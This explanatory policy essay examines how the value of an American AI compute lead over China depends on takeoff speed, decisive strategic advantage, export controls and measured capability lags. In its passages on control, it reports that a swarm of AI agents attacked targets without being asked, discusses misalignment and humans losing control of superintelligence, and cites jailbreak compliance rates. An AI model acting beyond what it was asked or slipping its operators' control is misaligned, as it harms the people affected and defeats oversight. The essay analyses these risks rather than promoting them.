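# How the value of an AI compute lead depends on takeoff speed and decisive strategic advantage

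## What compute leads, takeoff and decisive advantage mean

A compute lead is one side's advantage in compute, the total computing power available for developing and running artificial intelligence. This power comes from specialised chips in data centres that can hold many thousands of them. American companies have much more compute than Chinese ones. Since 2022 the US government has limited chip sales to China, partly to preserve that lead, and many proposals would have it restrict sales further.

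The value of such a lead depends on two ideas from an older and more speculative literature. One is takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. The other is decisive strategic advantage, an edge big enough to let its holder dominate the world. Someone who expects a takeoff of a few months and someone who expects thirty years of gradual improvement can agree on every chip count and still value the same lead very differently.

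### What the chips do

An AI company needs chips for training, experiments and inference. A new language model begins as billions of random numbers, and training adjusts them over weeks or months until the model predicts text well and then performs tasks well. Researchers also use chips to test new methods on small models before risking an expensive training run. Most ideas turn out not to help, and a lab with spare chips can test more of them. Inference means running the finished model, both to serve paying users and to run copies that write code and test ideas for the lab itself.

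More chips usually mean better models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, RAND Corporation, 2026) describes the scaling laws behind this, under which each doubling of compute or data brings a consistent fractional improvement in performance. Each doubling costs about twice as much as the one before, but developers have kept scaling up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) estimates that the computation used in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010.

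Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance, by roughly a factor of three every year on Forethought's figures. *Effective compute*, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, has therefore grown more than tenfold a year in training. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with between 100,000 and a million times the effective compute of GPT-2, a model about four years older. GPT-2 wrote grammatical nonsense, while GPT-4 could answer sophisticated questions about science and law.

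Better algorithms can make up for having fewer chips. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a country with a third as many chips as its rival but algorithms a year ahead has the same effective compute. But chips also determine how many copies of a model a country can run at once. If two countries have equally good models, the one with ten times as many inference chips has ten times the AI workforce.

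### Chips, months and capability

"The lead" can mean any of three quantities. A compute lead is the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's, such as 10 to 1. A capability lead is the number of months the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. A capability gap is the difference in what the two sides' best systems can do on a given day.

How much capability a lead of a given length represents depends on the speed of progress. If effective compute grows tenfold a year and the follower is six months behind, its best model has about a third of the effective compute of the leader's. That is a noticeable difference between two products, but probably nothing worse. If progress were ten times faster and the lead somehow stayed at six months, the lead would equal five years of progress at the old rate. The leader's best model would then have 100,000 times the effective compute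 of the follower's, which is at the low end of the range for the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as writing that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if there is a rapid intelligence explosion.

### The intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He gave the better-known version of this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reproduces the central passage, in which Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual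 activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting explosion would "unquestionably" leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention humanity ever needs to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* includes this condition when it quotes him.

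Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. He gave a reason to think that improvement could feed on itself, but his argument doesn't establish how fast this would happen. Each generation of machines may find the next design harder, or may have to wait for slow physical work such as building chip factories and running long experiments. Sarma and colleagues describe a "persistent bottleneck" view on which a decade or more might separate AI that fully automates research from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Other writers expect that better algorithms could sustain the process without any growth in the stock of chips, which is called a "software-only" intelligence explosion. Economists and AI researchers have since modeled the feedback, and their results depend on how steeply the difficulty of further improvement rises.

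### Two measures of takeoff speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, measured takeoff speed by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, he called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. Even an eighteen-month takeoff would count as moderate.

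Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an economic measure of takeoff speed in 2018. He called takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At growth of about 3% a year, doubling takes more than two decades. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. So even a slow takeoff, which Christiano thought more likely, would mean far faster growth than the world economy has ever seen.

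A reply posted under the essay *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* gives a simple example. Suppose that AI substitutes perfectly for human work, so total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year while human output barely grows. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes the total from two units to four. Four years before that year began, AI output was only about 1% of human output. Total output therefore grew from roughly one unit to two over those four years, which is a full doubling once a little human growth is included, so the example just barely counts as a slow takeoff.

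If AI output instead quadruples every year, takeoff is fast by Christiano's measure, even though the underlying technology makes no sudden jump. The economy doubles in the year when AI goes from 50% of human output to 200%, after growing by only about half in the previous four years. The same reply lists forces that would make takeoff slower in practice. Humans and AIs working together may produce more than the sum of their separate outputs, and extra AI researchers would still have to wait for computers to run experiments on.

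The essay objects that AI could improve steadily for years while remaining too small a part of the economy to affect world output, and then affect it suddenly. The measures can also diverge in the opposite direction. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI could improve rapidly inside laboratories before anyone deploys the results, so a takeoff that is fast in calendar time would not show up in economic statistics for a while.

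Clock time seems a better guide to the value of a compute lead than the economic measure, because a rival needs time to copy, steal or retaliate. But the economic measure is still useful because it reflects how far weaker AI has spread. In a slow takeoff of the kind Christiano describes, weaker AI has spread through both countries' factories and armies before the strongest systems appear, so the leader faces a much more formidable follower.

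Neither measure specifies when takeoff starts. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive work, could arrive next year and take fifteen years to become superintelligence, or arrive in 2050 and take a month. In a statement reproduced on LessWrong as *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI sorts the possibilities into a two-by-two grid, soon or late against slow or fast, and reports that many at the company consider "soon and slow" the safest combination. We therefore learn little about the value of a six-month lead from a forecast that AGI will arrive soon.

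### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom also named the concept of a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as a level of "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination" (quoted in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, 2023). That paper proposes a more specific test, under which the holder must have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents.

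Ordinary large advantages fall well short of a decisive strategic advantage. The United States has the world's largest military budget but cannot dictate terms to Russia, China or even North Korea. What counts as decisive also depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

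The hard historical case is the American monopoly on atomic bombs after 1945. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by striking Soviet cities before the Soviet Union had a bomb. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had recently survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, it had decent air defences, and destroying a few cities might only have sent its army across the rest of Europe. Neither view can be tested, but the exchange brings out two conditions missing from the bare definition: an advantage in weapons is decisive only if the holder is willing to use it and the victim can't withstand the attack.

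Christiano agreed with Bostrom, in the same discussion, that there were several reasons to expect a decisive strategic advantage from a very fast takeoff, especially if it surprised most of the world. Without such a jump in AI abilities, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He was considering a small group, and noted that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still account for only a modest fraction of world output if it became 10,000 times more productive. A country starts with far more output, so it would need a much smaller productivity gain to reach the same share, but it also starts with armed rivals watching it.

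*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) reconstructs Bostrom's argument as a series of propositions, including that a system which undergoes an intelligence explosion will probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. It objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a way that anyone could quantify. The objection also applies to national leads, because without a measure nobody can say how large a capability gap would be "sufficient". Some writers on the US-China race therefore use a narrower concept. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses "decisive military advantage", which it ties to the leader's ability to undermine a nuclear power's threat of retaliation.

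### From export controls to dominance

Export controls are government limits on selling certain goods abroad, in this case advanced chips and the machines that make them. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave the reasoning in a September 2022 speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. He said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational ones such as advanced logic and memory chips. The first sweeping rules followed in October. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a hostile but useful history, traces them to the beliefs that governments can steer AI by restricting hardware and that China depends on a few "choke point" technologies. Later rules changed the performance thresholds, covered more chipmaking tools and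 blacklisted many more Chinese firms. In April 2025 the government also stopped sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier limits, and in May it withdrew a Biden-era plan to regulate where advanced chips could go. Washington has both loosened and tightened the rules since. The Cairo Review counts the strong models that the Chinese firm DeepSeek released in late 2024 and early 2025 as evidence that the controls fail. Jack Clark of the American AI company Anthropic drew nearly the opposite lesson, that DeepSeek might be a closer competitor if it had all the compute it wanted.

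Sullivan was talking about chips, and "as large as possible" gives no hint of how much is enough or for what. To get from his lead to anything like Bostrom's prize, five things have to hold:

1. The leader has more *usable* compute, after smuggling, foreign rentals and the rival's own chip production.
2. The extra compute turns into months of lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that a rival able to steal a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, may always catch up.
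3. The months amount to a large capability gap, which depends mostly on how fast takeoff is.
4. The leader can turn the gap into military or economic power while it lasts.
5. The leader's position survives whatever the rival does in response, including sabotage or war.

A planner who gives each of these five an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about a 33% chance. Even if one fails, the lead may still have a more modest use, such as providing time to make the technology safe.

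## The argument for keeping an American lead

The chain from chips to dominance describes how a compute lead could pay off. It doesn't explain why the United States in particular should hold the lead, or what happens if the leader loses control of what it builds. Anyone arguing for an American lead has to cover those points as well, and the full argument has five premises:

1. Compute sets the frontier: the side with far more of it will build the best AI.
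2. The lead lasts or grows, so the follower doesn't catch up before the leader has made use of it.
3. The lead converts into a large advantage in military or economic power, perhaps a decisive one.
4. The holder keeps control of its AI and uses it well.
5. The rival can't stop any of this, whether by sabotage, by war or by threatening either.

Some supporters of the same export controls hold much stronger versions of these premises than others do. One may think that the United States can stay a year ahead with continued effort, and that the benefits are better drones and a bigger software industry. Another may think that the gap will widen by itself until no army can resist the United States. The weaker version alone could justify most current policy.

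*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* sorts expert opinion into camps that divide along these premises. Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" expect whoever first builds superintelligence to gain overwhelming power over everyone else, and assume its operators will be able to control it. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" expect much the same speed and power but think humans will lose control. Adherents of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without giving any country a weapon that beats everyone else's. The paper acknowledges that many experts hedge between camps, but its taxonomy shows that a person can expect superintelligence within a few years and still reject the case for an American lead, and that someone who doubts superintelligence altogether can accept a version of it.

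### When months are enough

Aschenbrenner's argument needs nearly all five premises, most of them in their strongest form. In *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 essay series, he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He argued that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive because, in a rapid intelligence explosion, months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. He expected militaries without superintelligence to become "hopelessly outclassed" within years, and he thought the advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. The technologies he had in mind include superhuman hacking, billions of drones, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

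He can relax only the premise that the lead lasts. If the intelligence explosion takes a year, a lead of a few months has to survive only that year. Without a rapid explosion, a few months is roughly the time between two product releases. He also thought China had a clear path to "putting up a very serious fight", so he did not take an American win for granted.

Aschenbrenner also proposed that Washington offer China a deal once it became clear that the United States would win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI, in exchange for a regime of nonproliferation and safety norms. He wanted this partly to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage.

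The timing of a deal looks very difficult. China has to recognise that it has lost while there is still time to sign, when it presumably still has working missiles and hackers. If the intelligence explosion takes only months, China may have just weeks between clearly losing and being helpless, and its government might not spend them negotiating. A slower takeoff would leave more time for a deal, but then a few months' lead wouldn't make the outcome clear.

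### From a temporary lead to a durable one

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more hedged case in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. DeepSeek had just released models that came close to American ones at a lower cost, and Nvidia's share price had dropped about 17%. Amodei argued that the releases made export controls even more important, although it was natural to infer from them that chips mattered less than Washington had thought.

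Amodei's argument starts with efficiency. Labs regularly find what he calls compute multipliers, such as a change that lets them do for $5 million what used to cost $10 million. They still spend the $10 million, but get a smarter model for it, because smarter models are worth so much. Amodei also expected both American and Chinese labs to adopt DeepSeek's innovations soon. If both sides have the same multipliers, efficiency raises the value of everyone's chips, and the side with more chips stays ahead.

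DeepSeek's low cost was also less surprising than it looked. Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year. He allowed another factor of two because DeepSeek's base model was weaker than the American frontier, so the model could cost an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier and still be on trend. By his account, it came close to American models that were seven to ten months older. DeepSeek reportedly owned about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the big American labs had. If those figures are right, the episode is weak evidence of what a lab can do when it is really short of chips.

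Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips, cost at least tens of billions of dollars, and most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that smugglers can hide a billion dollars' worth of chips, but that a hundred billion dollars' worth would be much harder to hide. Export controls could therefore determine whether the world is "bipolar", with both the United States and China having such AI, or "unipolar", with only the United States and its allies having it. In the unipolar world, their temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help build smarter AI.

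Amodei called this "at least the possibility" and said it was unclear whether a unipolar world would last. He had gone further in an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he imagined an "eternal 1991" in which democracies keep the upper hand. Anthropic had been bolder still in a pitch deck for investors, predicting that the companies with the best 2025/26 models would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. That forecast could still come true, but in May 2026 Anthropic estimated that American systems were "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones.

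Amodei's essay relies at least as much on his fear of a bipolar world as on his hope for a unipolar one. He thought that even if the two countries had equally good AI systems, China could direct more talent, capital and attention to military uses, and its large industrial base could help it take a commanding lead. He described the goal as preventing authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, while letting everyone share the benefits in science and medicine. This defensive argument assumes that a Chinese lead, or even parity, could turn into dominance, but it is easier to accept because it doesn't require the United States to dominate anyone.

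If factories matter so much that China would win from a position of equality in AI, its factories should also offset part of an American lead, which is a problem for the hopeful half of Amodei's essay. He can still be right that a big enough lead would outweigh them. But that lead would also have to make up for America's industrial deficit, and he doesn't estimate the deficit's size.

### A lead without a finish line

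Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months if they close the loopholes in export controls and disrupt large-scale distillation, in which Chinese labs train their models on the outputs of American ones. It describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, democracies hold that lead and set the rules for AI. In the other, Washington has done nothing, and Chinese labs have used American chips to catch up or pull ahead.

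The paper argues that a lead can last because it compounds. A lab that can run more experiments should also discover better algorithms sooner, and this effect should strengthen as AI does more of the research. Anthropic's public case for controls also rests on what a government can affect. In Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. China's engineers and power stations also matter, but the US government can't limit China's access to them.

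Yet the same paper describes the contest as ongoing and rejects the idea that one side will conclusively win at some point. It lists four fronts: the quality of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic transition. It concedes that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, argues that having the best model decides nearly the whole contest.

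Anthropic sees several uses for a lead besides world domination. One is early access to dangerous capabilities. Its Claude Mythos Preview model can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure while the United States had no equivalent. The paper predicts that governments would deploy a new capability of this kind within weeks, so a country twelve months behind would be exposed to it for most of a year. Early access would therefore be valuable even if AI improved steadily, without an intelligence explosion.

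The target of a 12-to-24-month lead is harder to interpret because its value depends on the pace of progress. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that pace, the lead would be a 10-fold to 100-fold advantage, far short of the 100,000-fold or greater difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4. It would provide a very strong commercial and intelligence position, but probably not a decisive one. But Anthropic also expects "a period of great acceleration". If progress becomes several times faster, the same lead could cover a change at least as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. People who agree on the target may therefore expect quite different advantages from it.

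Part of Anthropic's case that democracies would use AI better than the Chinese Communist Party rests on evidence about present models. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In US government tests, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking method, compared with 8% for American reference models. These results are a reason to worry about who can misuse Chinese models, but they are much weaker evidence about whether either country could control a system far smarter than its operators.

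The political argument is that authoritarian rulers have always depended on human enforcers, and AI could end that dependence. I find nothing in this argument that limits it to authoritarians.

An American president with automated police and soldiers would also need fewer people to cooperate. Courts and elections make abuse less likely, but they work partly because officials can refuse unlawful orders. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones and would profit from the policies it recommends, which is a reason to check its argument carefully.

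### What Washington wants

A government can pursue dominance in AI without believing in an intelligence explosion, much as it might pursue dominance in aircraft. President Trump's stated reasons are mostly commercial. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, a Reuters story from 29 September 2026, reports that he thinks governing AI jointly with Chinese president Xi Jinping would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors. This argument assumes that compute matters and that better AI is worth money and useful to the armed forces. The lead doesn't have to widen by itself, because the government can keep renewing it.

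Some officials go further. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Taken literally, this means that AI outweighs industry, energy and alliances, which is close to Aschenbrenner's position. According to the Cairo Review, many American policymakers and think tanks similarly believe that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins. But politicians exaggerate, and the policies don't require this belief.

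Those policies control chips tightly and the companies that use them lightly. On 29 September Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as inaugurating an "era of super intelligence". *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) describes the new phrase as the government's preferred term in official documents and communications. The term covers AI in general, so a federal rule about "super intelligence" chips applies to ordinary AI chips and implies nothing about superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

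The same day, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a safety accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls on advanced models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements.

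Trump has also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters on 26 September, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). But he and Xi had just agreed to create a channel for discussing AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump argued that rules on AI might slow down innovators, and Xi wanted people to stay in charge of the technology, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

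A new chip rule took effect on 19 November. It is meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by remotely using chips in data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. It formally repeals most of the Biden-era rule that the government had stopped enforcing in 2025, including a category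 for controlling exports of model weights. Washington is therefore protecting its lead in chips more firmly than the finished models that a rival might copy.

The four positions need the premises in different strengths:

| Position | Compute sets the frontier | The lead lasts or grows | It converts into power | The holder controls its AI and uses it well | The rival can't stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
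| Aschenbrenner | Yes | Long enough to get through an explosion | Decisively | Yes, even for superintelligence | Yes, or it accepts a deal |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Yes | Perhaps durably | Enough for military dominance | Yes, even for AI smarter than almost all humans | Yes, if the lead is to last |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Yes | For 12 to 24 months | Substantially, on several fronts | Yes, and a lead should help | Only enough to keep the lead |
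| US government, modest version | Yes | Only with constant renewal | Somewhat | Yes, but for weaker AI | Only enough to keep competing |

### Who would control the winner's AI?

Supporters of a lead defend the premise about control least often. Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, questions it in *The Race to What?* (2026). He accepts that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues. But he calls the step from "China might lead in AI" to "China could militarily dominate democracies" an "incomplete link chain", a term from competitive debating. One country could lead in cyber offence while another leads in robotics or in getting AI into factories. Drones need minerals, engineers and supply lines as well as software. He also asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all those other sources of power, we should assume that the United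 States will still control it.

The argument for keeping an American lead assumes that AI can be powerful enough to deliver a decisive advantage and that the United States can control it. These premises are in tension, because the more powerful AI has to be to deliver that advantage, the harder it probably is to control. For example, a planner might see a 90% chance that the United States can control AI good enough to improve its drones and cyber defences, but only a 50% chance that it can control AI capable of disarming a nuclear power. A planner who wants a decisive advantage has to use the 50% estimate.

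Bauschard hasn't shown that such AI would escape human control. A system could be very capable and still do what its operators ask. There may also be a useful middle range where AI is strong enough to matter greatly in war but weak enough for people to supervise. Anthropic's contest on four fronts fits fairly well in that range, but Aschenbrenner's argument doesn't, because it depends on systems that make every existing military obsolete.

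Bauschard is less fair when he says Amodei assumes these systems will remain obedient instruments of nation-states. The essay he was answering, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), is largely about losing control. It describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked targets without being asked to, and says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Amodei also expects Chinese projects to run the risk of misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers didn't intend. He is weakest where he says, in a remark Bauschard quotes, that American companies are "carefully preventing" such risks, because the incidents in his own essay suggest the prevention is far from complete.

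Amodei's best answer is that a lead can provide the time needed to keep control. He gave it before Bauschard wrote, in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology. If the United States is two years ahead, he said, it might use six months of that lead to make its own systems safe and still be in front. If the two countries are level, each has to fear both that the other's AI is unsafe and that the other will dominate it, so neither can risk slowing down. Export controls help because they widen the gap without requiring American labs to go faster. In his 2026 essay, he makes the related claim that an extra year or two for safety work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordinated pacing could provide this time without giving up the American lead.

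On this account, the United States has to use its lead to gain control of AI systems, so a compute lead could be worth having even for someone who thinks the dominance doctrine is mostly fantasy. But this argument depends on takeoff speed as much as Aschenbrenner's does. Six months of safety work might be plenty if AI improves gradually and researchers can study each generation before the next. In a fast takeoff, the systems that most need study may not exist until the last few weeks. Amodei himself told ChinaTalk that the approach "may be futile".

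Beijing doesn't see the buffer as a safety measure. The 2026 essay asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports a hostile reply from China's commerce ministry. Bauschard similarly thinks an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window".

American companies would also have to spend the time on safety instead of racing one another. Amodei replied to ChinaTalk that a single law can bind all of them but can't bind rival states. The September accord is voluntary, and Trump said three days before signing it that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes".

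## How more chips become months of lead

Amodei's idea of spending six months on safety while staying ahead assumes a two-year lead. Export controls can create that lead only indirectly, by changing how many chips each country has. How many months of lead a chip advantage provides depends on how quickly the country with fewer chips improves.

### From a ratio to a length of time

Suppose both countries use the same algorithms, and the ability of each country's best model depends only on its effective compute. The leader has R times as much effective compute as the follower, and the follower's grows g-fold every year. After T years the follower has g^T times what it started with. It reaches the leader's present level when that multiple equals R:

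g^T = R, so T = log R / log g

With a 10-to-1 advantage and tenfold annual growth, T is exactly one year. The formula can also convert a time lag into an effective ratio. For a follower seven months behind and growing tenfold a year, that ratio is 10^(7/12), or only about 3.8 to 1.

The lead in time is proportional to the logarithm of the compute ratio, so each doubling of the ratio adds the same amount of time, 3.6 months at tenfold annual growth. To extend a one-year lead to two years, the leader has to raise the ratio from 10:1 to 100:1.

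Tenfold annual growth is a round number. Forethought estimates that training computation grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. These multiply to 13.5, which reduces the value of a 10-to-1 advantage to just under eleven months. Training computation figures from Epoch AI, an AI research institute, for GPT-4 in March 2023 and xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 imply growth of about 3.9-fold a year, although the Grok figure is speculative. With the same threefold gain from algorithms, a 10-to-1 advantage would be worth about eleven months.

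These are mostly growth rates for the leader, but the formula requires the follower's. The Chinese figures in Epoch's list are much less regular. DeepSeek-V3 used about 3.4 × 10^24 operations in December 2024. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max may have used more than four times as much in September 2025, but Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, used only slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 that November. If the follower's computation stopped growing, it would have only the threefold annual gain from better algorithms, and a 10-to-1 lead would last 25 months. Export controls can therefore lengthen a lead both by raising the ratio and by slowing the follower's growth.

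The table shows the lead in months for several ratios and growth rates.

| Leader's advantage | Follower grows 3-fold a year | Follower grows 10-fold a year | Follower grows 13.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 to 1 | 12 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 to 1 | 25 | 12 | 11 |
| 25 to 1 | 35 | 17 | 15 |
| 50 to 1 | 43 | 20 | 18 |

### Counting the chips

The top row comes from *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators (chips specialised for AI) and China 4.6 million. China's total consisted of about 2.7 million chips that Nvidia had modified for the Chinese market and 1.9 million from Huawei.

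At tenfold growth, that ratio gives a lead of six months, close to what people have measured. The match is probably luck, because a count of chips treats a Huawei chip as equal to a much faster American one. Lennart Heim, a researcher who studies compute and export controls, estimated in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that it might take 300,000 of Huawei's best chips to replace 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. If the average American chip had the same threefold advantage, adjusting the CSIS count for it would give a ratio of about 9 to 1.

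Heim put the American advantage at roughly 10 to 1, although a chart in the same commentary shows the United States with 77% and China with 12%, which is closer to 6 to 1. The CSIS projection could also be wrong in either direction, because it included expected deliveries of Nvidia's H20, which Washington halted for a time in 2025, and left out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A ratio between 6 to 1 and 10 to 1 seems a reasonable estimate for 2025.

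Anthropic cites an analysis with much more lopsided figures. Based on the companies' plans, it projects that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, or ratios of 25 and 50 to 1. But each ratio compares only one year's output from two companies. Countries also have the chips they bought earlier, Nvidia sells to much of the world, China has other sources of chips, and Google and Amazon design their own.

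A more useful figure is Anthropic's other estimate, that the United States would have access to about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. At tenfold annual growth, that ratio gives a lead of 12.5 months, near the bottom of Anthropic's target range of 12 to 24 months. For the same ratio to give a 24-month lead, the follower's growth would have to fall to about 3.3-fold a year. Algorithms alone provide almost that much growth, so China's usable compute would have to almost stop growing.

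### Measuring the lag

Epoch estimates the capability lead with an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. A statistical model uses the test results to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how able each AI is. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored 145.05, almost the same as the 144.92 scored by OpenAI's o4-mini, released that April. By that comparison, Moonshot was just under seven months behind.

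In Epoch's data, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with lags ranging from four to fourteen months. The average lag implies an effective ratio of 1.9 to 1 at threefold annual growth, 3.8 to 1 at tenfold and 4.6 to 1 at 13.5-fold. No plausible growth rate would make a seven-month lag imply the 10-to-1 advantage that Heim describes.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) got a similar result for a newer model. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, including cyber security and mathematics, and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model was level with American models that were only two months old.

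The disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's model scored 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private CAISI test, in which models rewrite software in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model for well-known tests, and some of those tests are now too easy to separate good models from the best. CAISI is part of a government that wants to be ahead, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results, so its figure deserves more weight than DeepSeek's.

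The argument intensified on 16 July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that the US led by six to twelve months. Analysts quoted in Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) thought the gap could now be weeks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

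A pseudonymous analyst, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, measured the gap in several ways and got answers from about one month to nearly nine:

| Method | Months behind |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, against the nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, comparing trend lines | 2.9 |
| Epoch's index, against the nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
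| Epoch's index, comparing trend lines | 6.1 |
| Time for Moonshot or Z.AI to match Claude Mythos Preview | 8.6 to 8.8 |

The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to AI agents and short coding problems, which are Kimi K3's strengths. Epoch's index draws on a wider range of tests and adjusts for their difficulty. K3's results are uneven across tasks. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that it ranked first at building web pages but got only about 39% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was significantly worse than the best recent models at hacking tasks. Someone worried about cyber attacks should therefore use a different estimate of the lead from someone choosing a web design tool.

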